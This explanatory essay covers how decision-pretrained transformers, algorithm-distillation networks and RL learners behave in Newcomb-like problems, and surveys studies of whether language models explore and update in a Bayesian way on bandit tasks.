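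*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) similarly distinguishes CDT, which intervenes on the action, from EDT, which conditions on it, and *functional decision theory* (FDT), which chooses the rule that produces it. The paper also explains that EDT needs only observations of similar agents facing the same problem, while CDT needs an experiment that randomises actions in a way the predictor could not have foreseen.

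Under the average-reward standard, the labels depend on where the records came from. Suppose one player chooses at random and the predictor knows only the player's policy. The box is then full equally often whichever action the player takes, so taking both boxes averages a thousand dollars more. If the records instead come from many players with different habits, habitual one-boxers find the box full more often, and taking one box averages more.

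Average reward and best policy also disagree when both boxes are transparent. In this variant, the predictor puts in the million only after forecasting that the player will take one box on seeing it. Once the million is visible, taking both boxes pays a thousand dollars more. But with a 90% accurate predictor, players whose policy is to take one box average about 900,000, while those who would take both average 101,000. The labels for the three variants are:

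| Labelling standard | Forecast tracks the action | Forecast tracks only one player's policy | Million visible before the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best given the contents | Both | Both | Both |
| Best average reward per action | One | Both | Both |
| Best policy | One | One | One |

Within each cell of the table, the label is always the same, so an ideal DPT assigns it probability 1. The network therefore fully inherits the labeller's standard when there is only one kind of problem and the network can recognise it.

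### An uncertain predictor

Inheritance fails when the network doesn't know how good the predictor is. The figures below are calculations for an ideal network, not experimental results.

With probability $q$, the predictor is accurate and forecasts the player's action correctly 90% of the time. Otherwise it guesses by tossing a fair coin. The labeller has access to each task's predictor type and labels the task with the action that has the higher average reward. The label is "one" when the predictor is accurate and "both" when it guesses, because a guess is unrelated to the player's choice and taking the second box adds a thousand dollars.

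A player who doesn't know which kind it is facing can expect

$$\text{one: } 900{,}000\,q + 500{,}000\,(1-q) \qquad \text{both: } 101{,}000\,q + 501{,}000\,(1-q).$$

The difference is $800{,}000q-1{,}000$, so taking one box is better whenever $q$ exceeds 0.00125.

Now let $q=0.1$. Taking one box is worth 540,000 and taking both is worth 461,000. But 90% of the training labels are "both", so the ideal DPT, like a posterior sampler, takes both boxes 90% of the time and averages 468,900. Greedy choice always takes both boxes and averages only 461,000. The labeller, in the network's position, would apply the same standard to the averages and take one box.

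With an accurate predictor, taking one box is better by 799,000, while with a guessing predictor, taking both is better by only 1,000. As in the three-drug example, the labels don't record these differences, so the network has no information about the stakes. Unlike in that example, the best choice under uncertainty does appear as a label, but the network chooses it only as often as it appeared in training.

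A labeller who also didn't know the kind of predictor would write "one" in every task, and the network would always take one box.

Repetition also reduces the damage, because the payoff reveals the forecast whichever action the network takes. Each correct forecast multiplies the odds that the predictor is accurate by 1.8, and each wrong one divides them by five. From a starting probability of 10%, four correct forecasts in a row raise the probability to 54%. Even a greedy policy would then switch to taking one box, although it never learned anything in the bandit with a safe arm and a risky arm.

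### Learners that settle on two boxes

Labels can also come from a reinforcement-learning algorithm, as in AD and in the DPT trained on PPO's final policies. The disposition the network inherits then depends on what that algorithm learns when someone is predicting it.

Bell and colleagues study this with *Newcomblike decision processes*, which are MDPs whose rewards and transitions can depend directly on the agent's policy. In their practical example, a self-driving car tries driving carefully on randomly chosen days. Other drivers can't tell which days those are, and the experiment will probably favour careful driving. But once drivers know that this type of car is always careful, they may cut in front of it more, slowing its journeys.

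In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the transparent box holds 5. If $p$ is the agent's probability of taking one box, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability $p$. The average rewards are

$$\text{one: } 10p \qquad \text{both: } 10p+5 \qquad \text{whole policy: } 5+5p.$$

The best policy is to always take one box, which earns a reward of 10. But for any fixed policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one.

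A *value-based* learner estimates each action's value and increasingly chooses the action with the highest estimate. Suppose it almost always takes one box and earns about 10. When it occasionally tries both, it gets about 15, so its estimate for "both" rises and it switches. The predictor adjusts to the new policy and leaves the opaque box empty, so taking both now yields 5 and taking one yields 0. The learner earns half as much as before, but it doesn't switch back because taking one box would now earn even less.

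Bell and colleagues prove more generally that if such a learner settles on a policy, that policy must be *strongly ratifiable*, meaning that every action it takes is the best one available, given that the agent has that policy. The proof requires that the learner eventually becomes greedy and that its value estimates become accurate. Q-learning and SARSA meet the second requirement if they keep trying every action, their learning rates are suitable, and the environment responds continuously to changes in the policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only strongly ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes.

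A learner that stops exploring only has to meet a weaker condition, that the actions it takes are equally good. Every policy that doesn't randomise meets this condition, including always taking one box. Such a learner could keep earning 10 because it never finds out what taking both boxes would pay.

A ratifiable policy can be the best one, as in Death in Damascus, where the only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. But an *epsilon-greedy* learner, which takes the action with the highest estimated value except for a small share of random moves, can't settle on an even mixture. In simulations of a similar problem, *softmax* learners, whose action probabilities vary smoothly with their value estimates, reliably reached the ratifiable mixture, provided their randomness decreased slowly enough. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with heavy penalties for losing, simulated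 epsilon-greedy learners kept switching between actions at increasingly long intervals.

Bell and colleagues leave open what happens with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. A comment on *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, analyzes the basic method, REINFORCE. Suppose the reward is $10p-x$, where $p$ is the probability that the agent takes one box, and $x$ is 1 if it takes one box and 0 if it takes both. The average reward is $9p$, so raising $p$ would increase it. But REINFORCE compares runs of a network with the same weights, and therefore the same $p$. Only $x$ differs between the runs, so those that took both boxes score one point more. The update therefore lowers $p$, which lowers the average reward.

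### When repeated play leads to one box

Others have reached the opposite conclusion about learners in Newcomb's problem. In a comment on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), Vanessa Kosoy claims that any reinforcement-learning algorithm that plays the problem repeatedly will learn to take one box, "simply because one-boxing gives it the money". *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows that an agent that repeats whatever led to high rewards in similar problems ends up following EDT.

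These claims are compatible with the theorem because they concern different predictors. If the predictor is right 90% of the time about the action the agent actually takes, even when the agent randomises, one-boxing yields 900,000 on average and two-boxing yields 101,000. Bell and colleagues note that this is an ordinary MDP, and a value-based learner will learn to take one box. Their own predictor knows the policy but not the random draw. They consider this more realistic for AI systems, because an AI system can choose pseudo-randomly while someone with access to its source code can work out the probabilities.

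Kosoy makes a similar distinction later in the same discussion. If the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, the agent will come to take one box, but if it only analyses the agent's source code, the agent will come to take both. In the first case, the agent's current choice causes the next prediction. Suppose the predictor always expects the agent to repeat its last choice. Taking one box then costs a thousand dollars now and puts a million in the next round's box. This is worthwhile for any agent that values a dollar in the next round at more than a tenth of a cent today. With Bell and colleagues' prizes of 10 and 5, the agent would have to value a unit of reward in the next round more than half as much as a unit now.

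Abram Demski replies that an agent may care too little about the next round if the encounters are far apart. It would then take both boxes every time, while wishing it were the sort of agent that predictably took one. Kosoy accepts that taking both is right for an agent with those preferences. Demski does not think discounting resolves the question, because a predictor that reasons about the agent's code could be right in the first round, and an agent disposed to take one box would then earn more even in that round.

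A comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explains why ordinary training favours causal behaviour. Once the policy is fixed, the action is a random draw unrelated to anything else in the environment, so it can make a difference only through its effects. As an exception, the commenter notes that training rewards cooperation when two copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma with the same random numbers, because the copies always make the same move.

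Learners that compare whole policies should also come to take one box. Readers of the Kimi post suggest evolution strategies, which try many small random changes to a network's weights and move towards the versions that earn more. The value of $p$ then differs between versions, and those more likely to take one box find the opaque box full more often. This is the readers' conjecture, and one of them notes that it depends on the exact payoffs.

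### What a copy of the learner would do

Suppose a softmax learner plays Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem. At first it has no preference, so $p$ is 1/2 and it earns 7.5 per round on average. If it settles, it takes both boxes and earns 5, so its learning history shows a decline. An ideal AD network that sees the whole history would reproduce this decline, just as it would reproduce a source's improvement, because it is trained to predict the next action accurately whether or not that action is better.

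A DPT whose labels come from the learner's final policy would do worse at the start, because it would take both boxes from the first round and earn 5 throughout. A DPT with the same architecture, optimiser and contexts but labels from the best policy would earn 10.

If the predictor tracks the action instead, the histories end with the learner taking one box, and both kinds of network would copy that. Moving them to a predictor that knows only the policy would help to show what they had learned. A network that had learned the fixed rule "take one box" would go on earning 10. For a network that had learned to compare average payoffs and sometimes try the other action, taking both boxes would at first pay 15. It should then drift towards taking both, as the original learner would, even with frozen weights, because its policy can still change with the context. The predictor would respond to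 that change, so the more faithful copy of the learning algorithm would end up earning less.

### Overseers and agents with different theories

*Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) shows how two decision theories can operate in one system. An *approval-directed agent* takes the action for which it expects the highest score from an overseer. The overseer bases the score on an estimate of how good the outcome is. The agent and the overseer can each use either evidential or causal decision theory to calculate expected values. In reinforcement learning, the reward function acts as the overseer.

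If the overseer sees how much money the agent made and uses that as the score, an evidential agent takes one box and a causal agent takes both, whatever decision theory the overseer holds.

If the overseer sees only the action, its decision theory determines the agent's choice. With a 90% accurate predictor, an evidential overseer gives 900,000 points for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both. A causal overseer, who thinks the opaque box is full with some fixed probability $m$, gives $1{,}000{,}000m$ for one box and 1,000 more for both. Because the score depends only on the action, evidential and causal agents expect the same scores and make the same choice, taking one box under the evidential overseer and both under the causal one.

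| What the overseer sees | Evidential agent, causal overseer | Causal agent, evidential overseer |
|---|---|---|
| The payoff | One box | Both boxes |
| Only the action | Both boxes | One box |

Oesterheld recommends that designers who want the overseer's decision theory to determine the agent's choices have the overseer assign rewards before it observes the outcome. These rewards would be less accurate, which might slow learning. If the overseer uses both the action and the outcome, the designer has to align both the overseer's and the agent's decision theories. The analysis covers single decisions by an agent that already has a model of the world, and does not cover how the agent learns.

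A labeller who works out the best action from a formula resembles an overseer who sees only the action. In a problem the network can recognise, the labeller's decision theory determines what the network does, just as the overseer's theory determines what the agent does. The resemblance breaks down under uncertainty, because a label, unlike a score, leaves out the size of the stakes. If an evidential overseer knows which kind of predictor it is in the uncertain predictor problem with $q=0.1$, an agent that doesn't know would average the overseer's possible scores, getting 540,000 for one box and 461,000 for both, and would take one box. Oesterheld's proof relies on the fact that averaging a better-informed estimate over the missing information gives the estimate one would make without that information.

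Averaging the best action, "one" or "both", over the two kinds of predictor gives the probability that each action is best, and the action most likely to be best may not be the one with the higher expected reward. In this example, a network trained to predict the overseer's scores and take the action with the higher score would therefore keep the overseer's disposition, while a DPT trained on the same overseer's best actions would lose it.

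### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to test a DPT or an AD network on a Newcomb-like problem. Bell and colleagues simulated simple value-based learners. The infra-Bayesian agent one-boxed when the predictor was accurate enough, but it had the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn. The Kimi post reports that training a language model with reinforcement learning in prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself made it defect. This training changed the model's weights, and the model learned nothing in context.

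A two-armed bandit, with one arm for each choice, would be enough for a direct test. A program would forecast either the player's action or only the probability of each action. The experimenter could train a separate network on each of the three kinds of label and compare the networks' choices when the context is empty. With an uncertain predictor, $q=0.1$ and labels based on average reward, an ideal DPT that samples its actions would take one box in 10% of first rounds. If a trained network took one box much more often than that, the label frequencies could not explain its choices.

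## Evidence from larger models and language models

In small bandits and grids, a researcher can compute the exact posterior and compare a network with it. That isn't feasible for the 209 training tasks of Vintix II, the large DPT that Polubarov and colleagues built, let alone for a language model trained on a large part of the internet, so the evidence at this scale is mostly about how well the models perform and how they tend to choose.

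### Decision pretraining with continuous actions

Training Vintix II to predict continuous actions with squared error would risk the loss of exploration seen in the pricing problem. Earlier continuous versions of the DPT instead predicted a bell curve over actions. A bell curve has a single peak, so it can't represent two good actions that lie far apart.

Polubarov and colleagues used *flow matching*, which trains a network to turn random noise into an action. Each training step draws a noise vector $x_0$ and a time $t$ between 0 and 1, and mixes the noise with the labelled action:

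$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,a^*.$$

The network receives $x_t$, $t$ and the transformer's summary $h$ of the context and query state. It learns to predict the direction from the noise to the action by minimising

$$\left\|v(h,x_t,t)-(a^*-x_0)\right\|^2.$$

To act, the network starts from fresh noise and follows its predicted directions in small steps until $t=1$. The end point is the action.

This is still a squared error, but it averages directions instead of actions. In the earlier case, the best price is 10 with probability 0.3 and 20 with probability 0.7. At $t=0$ the noise carries no information about the label, so the ideal direction points towards the average, 17. As $t$ grows, $x_t$ gives more information about which price it is heading for, and the path bends towards that price. With a perfectly trained network, starting numbers below about −0.52, which are drawn 30% of the time, end at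 10, and all others end at 20. The network therefore samples from the posterior, as it would after cross-entropy training.

Flow matching preserves posterior sampling in this sense only if the network is ideal. The labels are also the demonstrators' actions, which may not be the best ones, and the network still samples again at every step instead of once per episode.

As a check, Polubarov and colleagues drew 100 actions for each of several query states, using contexts of 0, 10, 100 and 500 demonstrator transitions. The actions were widely spread with no context, and the spread narrowed as the context grew. A posterior sampler would behave this way, but so would a network that copied the demonstrator with growing confidence. This narrowing is a much weaker requirement than the properties Chen and colleagues tested in small DPTs.

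In eight of the ten groups, the network did about as well on the 46 held-out tasks from an empty context as it did with expert demonstrations. This may not have required much exploration. On the training tasks in four of the groups, it nearly matched the demonstrators in its first episode, so what it had learned in training was almost enough by itself. Demonstrations clearly helped on the held-out tasks in the other two groups, which involved a robot arm and a pair of robot hands. These tasks were probably the least familiar to the network. The robot-arm tasks from the training set provide better evidence of adaptation. Polubarov and colleagues tested the network on these tasks with new goal positions, and from an empty context it reached 85% of the demonstrators' performance.

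When given demonstrations, Vintix II also did better than the original Vintix, which used algorithm distillation. The gain in normalised reward was 63% on the held-out robot-arm tasks but only 4% on a set of simulated walking robots and similar machines. Because Vintix II had 3.2 times as much data and a new final layer, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. Polubarov and colleagues conclude that such models are strong at exploitation but still limited in exploration.

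### Whether language models explore

Language models are transformers first trained to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of human writing. The loss is again cross-entropy, and the label is whatever the writer wrote next. Writers often had information that they left out of the text. A mechanic who recommends a replacement part on a forum may have inspected the car, and the writer of an answer key already had the answers. Other writers were guessing or describing their own trial and error. The theory of the DPT therefore does not clearly predict whether a language model will explore.

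Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandits described in words. In the main task, the best of five buttons paid out with probability 0.6 and the others with 0.4. The researchers varied the story in the prompt, whether it hinted at exploration, whether it listed every result or only averages, and whether the model could reason in writing first.

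With the most basic prompt, GPT-4 soon stopped choosing the best button in more than 60% of runs and never chose it again. Some other configurations instead kept choosing all the buttons about equally often. The only configuration that explored well was GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a summary of past results and step-by-step reasoning. Over 200 rounds, it earned rewards comparable to those of Thompson sampling. The same configuration failed without the summary.

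Greedy choice of the output doesn't explain these failures, because some configurations that sampled the model's answers, or asked it for probabilities and sampled from those, also failed. The successful configuration always took the most probable output. A DPT that always takes its most probable action can't explore in the bandit with a safe arm and a risky arm, so GPT-4's exploration presumably came from its written reasoning.

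*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested versions of Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights on ten-armed bandits lasting 50 rounds. With written reasoning, the smallest model tried 40% of the arms on average and the other two tried 65%. Without reasoning, all three tried about 25%. When Schmied and colleagues made the largest model try every arm once first, it almost matched UCB, which suggests that its main weakness was in gathering evidence rather than using it.

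Another test used random histories in which one arm was repeated up to 100 times. The smallest model mostly chose the repeated arm, even when its rewards were low, while the largest rarely did. This mistake could be a form of self-delusion, in which the model has learned to treat an author's repeated choice as a recommendation, but a model that merely copied frequent words would make the same mistake.

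Reasoning also helped in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025), which measured *directed exploration*, or choosing options because they are uncertain. Models that reasoned before answering reached human levels of directed exploration when payouts were fixed, but not when they changed over time.

Some newer models explore simple bandits well. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three models a choice of three arms, named with random strings, with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25. They scaled regret so that always choosing the worst arm scores 1. When rewards had no noise, UCB and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite both scored 0.15, and Qwen3-32B scored 0.15 or 0.16 depending on the story. OLMo 3.1 did worse, at 0.29 to 0.47. This is close to the easiest possible bandit, because one pull of each arm reveals the best one and the prompt supplied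 the averages. On harder search problems, *Failing to Explore* (2026) found that simple explore-then-exploit programs beat the models it tested on every task, at every budget.

### Running out of things to try

In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) tested five models on a simulated laboratory search. There are 160,000 candidates, each a string of four letters, and only 7% of them work. The model has 60 measurements, each with an error of about 7%, and can use each one to test a new candidate or re-test an old one. It then nominates one candidate. One set of candidate values was artificial, and another came from GB1, a real protein, with scrambled names so that models couldn't answer from memory. The best possible score is 8.76 on both.

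For comparison, a simple guessing rule tries one-letter changes to its best candidate so far and re-tests that candidate a fixed number of times per round. Karim and Keon chose that number after seeing which value worked best, which gave the rule an advantage the models didn't have.

| | Share of re-tests, artificial values | Final pick, artificial values | Final pick, GB1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 4.78 |
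| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 4.90 |
| Guessing rule | 24% | 7.87 | 6.09 |

Every model did worse than the guessing rule on the artificial values. GPT-6.1 Sol did slightly better than the rule on GB1, though its lead is uncertain. Gemini 3.1 Pro's problem was that it often nominated a candidate it had tested only once.

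The first three models in the table spent at least half of their measurements on re-tests even when every reading was exact and a repeat could add nothing, so noise does not explain their excessive re-testing. Giving them a summary of past results hardly changed this, but giving them a list of untried candidates reduced re-testing in all three. They seem to have re-tested because they ran out of promising new candidates to name.

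A DPT doesn't have this difficulty in a bandit, where its output covers a fixed list of arms. A language model has to think of options as part of exploring. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, found that models are useful for suggesting candidates when there are many options with meaningful descriptions. Scrambled letters remove that advantage. The models in Karim and Keon's study also had no tools, so an agent that could write a search program might do much better.

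### Training language models to imitate UCB

If language models don't explore reliably by themselves, researchers can train them on the choices of an algorithm that does. In *EVOLvE*, Nie, Su and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash to predict UCB's next action from the history of a bandit task, which is algorithm distillation applied to a language model. They scored each system by its *win rate*, the share of comparisons with other systems in which it earned significantly more reward.

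Fine-tuning raised Flash's win rate from 27.7% to 65.6%, compared with 60.0% for the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro with its best prompt and 90.6% for UCB. Some of the skill carried over to harder problems. After training on easy bandits with five arms, Flash had a win rate of 48.4% on hard ones with 20 arms, compared with 34.0% for the original model given summarised results.

On a film-recommendation problem, where the best choice depends on the user, fine-tuning on raw histories gave a win rate of 28.6%. This rose to 89.3% when the histories included UCB's estimates and bonuses, close to UCB's own 96.4%. But the model then only had to add two numbers for each film and pick the largest total, which doesn't require learning how to estimate uncertainty.

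Schmied and colleagues got closer to the target on simple bandits. After training on 32,000 UCB games, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 had about the same regret as UCB over 50 rounds, whether or not the training data included written reasoning. They had also tested the largest Gemma 2 without this training, asking it to write out UCB's calculations and then act on them. It identified the right arm in 87% of its calculations. In those cases, it chose that arm only 21% of the time and chose the best-scoring arm among those it had already tried 58% of the time.

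Training a model to imitate an algorithm can also produce a strategy that differs from the algorithm's. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights, either on worked examples of UCB's calculations or by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 whenever the model's choice matched UCB's. The models trained by reinforcement learning often had lower average regret than UCB because they explored less, and they could give up on an arm for good after a few bad results. Both methods improved average performance but made early, permanent failures more common than in the original models.

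The length of the training games may help explain this. In *When Greedy Wins*, UCB's bonus for an arm with $N$ pulls at round $t$ is $0.5\sqrt{\ln t/N}$. At round 50, that is 0.99 for an arm pulled once and 0.16 for a leading arm pulled 40 times, so UCB will return to the arm pulled once only if its average is within 0.83 of the leader's. Single rewards in the Gaussian bandits have a standard deviation of 1, so the best arm's first reward can easily leave it further behind than that. UCB would eventually return to it, but rarely within the 50 rounds of a training game, so a model loses little in training by never learning to go back.

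### Training on an informed oracle's answers

A designer could replace the DPT's all-knowing labeller with one that has only the model's evidence and uses it well. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, compared the two kinds of labeller in a flight-booking task. The user has hidden preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred.

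Two models started from the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights. One learned from the flight that the user actually preferred, and the other from the recommendations of a Bayesian program that saw only the user's earlier choices. On new users, the first model agreed with the Bayesian program 69% of the time and the second 84%. The original model's rate was close to chance, which is one in three.

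Part of this gap could remain even with perfect training. A model trained on true choices learns how likely each flight is to be the favourite, whereas the Bayesian program picks the flight with the highest expected value. As with the three drugs, the most likely favourite can be a different option from the one with the highest expected value. But this can't explain the whole gap, because Tsvilodub and colleagues could also read the program's beliefs about the user less accurately from the internal states of the model trained on true choices than from those of the model trained on the program's recommendations. This is probably because similar histories come with different true choices, which makes those labels noisier than the program's recommendations and harder to learn from.

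The task does not test exploration, since the user reveals the preferred flight whatever the model recommends. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) includes information-gathering in training. Its teacher asks the question with the highest expected information gain, updates its beliefs from the answer, and passes on the questions and beliefs as training text. This kind of teacher could supply labels such as "press the light switch first", which an all-knowing teacher never gives.

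### Are language models Bayesian?

Chen and colleagues took their martingale test from Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*. The test checks whether a model's predictions stay the same on average after it generates more data for itself. Falck and colleagues ran such tests on Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using artificial data with a known source. The models could pass when they generated only a little data, but their predictions drifted when they generated more. Their uncertainty also did not shrink with more data as a Bayesian's would. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models was not Bayesian. The drift may matter less for an agent, because its rewards come from the environment rather than from its own predictions.

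A related objection is that language models change their predictions when the same examples come in a different order. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) attribute these changes to how transformers encode position. They also report that the models' predictions are closer to a Bayesian's than to the raw frequencies in the data, especially when there are few examples. This defends the Bayesian description as an average over orderings. That average is less useful for describing an agent, which reads its own history in one order and acts on the result. Position encoding also doesn't explain the failures of small DPTs, since Chen and colleagues' networks failed even after a redesign that made order irrelevant.

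*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) measured the drift from the models' own probabilities and found that it was concentrated early in a continuation. Fine-tuning against the drift reduced it sharply, so it is not an unavoidable property of transformers. However, the test measures only consistency, so a model that always gave a coin a 50% chance of heads would pass perfectly without learning anything from the tosses.

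### Newcomb-like questions

Researchers have also asked language models about Newcomb-like problems. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) describes a set of multiple-choice questions of two kinds. Attitude questions ask what the model favours, for example whether to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Capability questions test whether it can reason about such problems, for example by asking whether someone about to face Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes should buy a sleep mask.

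The study measures how similar two models are by counting how often they give the same answer on the set. Two models answering at random would agree about 34% of the time. Agreement above that level shows similar opinions, but not which decision theory either model follows when it acts.

Even if a model always answers "one box", its answers are weak evidence about its in-context algorithm. It may be repeating an argument from its training text, which presumably includes a lot of philosophy. A single question also gives the model no past choices and payoffs to learn from. And Gemma 2 failed to act on its own correct calculations, so a model's answers may not show what it would choose. A better test would have the model play repeatedly against a program that actually predicts its choices, as in the bandit experiment proposed for DPTs. This would also test whether the inheritance argument applies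 to language models.

### Unknown priors, unclear rewards and mixed labels

In a toy experiment the designer chooses the prior, but a language model's prior comes from its training text, and ordinary words can activate it. Austin and colleagues showed this by naming the arms "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", with "Lowest" as the best arm. With the plain bandit story and noiseless rewards, regret rose to 0.79 for both Qwen3-32B and OLMo 3.1, and to 0.27 for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

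This apparent failure to explore may be a reasonable response to a misleading name. If an arm called "Highest" gives a reward of 25, someone who trusts the name will expect the others to give less and so have no reason to try them. Without knowing the model's prior, an experimenter can't easily tell bad exploration from good exploration based on wrong expectations.

The reward signal is also more confounded, because the sign of a reward affects how much the models explore. In another test, Austin and colleagues subtracted 100 from every average reward, which turned 75, 50 and 25 into −25, −50 and −75. The differences between the arms, and therefore the regret from each choice, stayed the same, but the models explored much more. They apparently treated a negative number as evidence that something better was available, as it often is in ordinary text.

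Finally, a DPT's labels all follow a single standard. A language model learns to predict text that may come from an expert, a novice or someone making a joke, and later stages of training add other targets, which can change how much the model explores. When Schmied and colleagues trained the smallest Gemma 2 with reinforcement learning on bandit rewards, the share of arms it tried rose by 12 percentage points. Adding a bonus of 1 during training each time the model tried a new arm raised the share further, from 50% to 70%.
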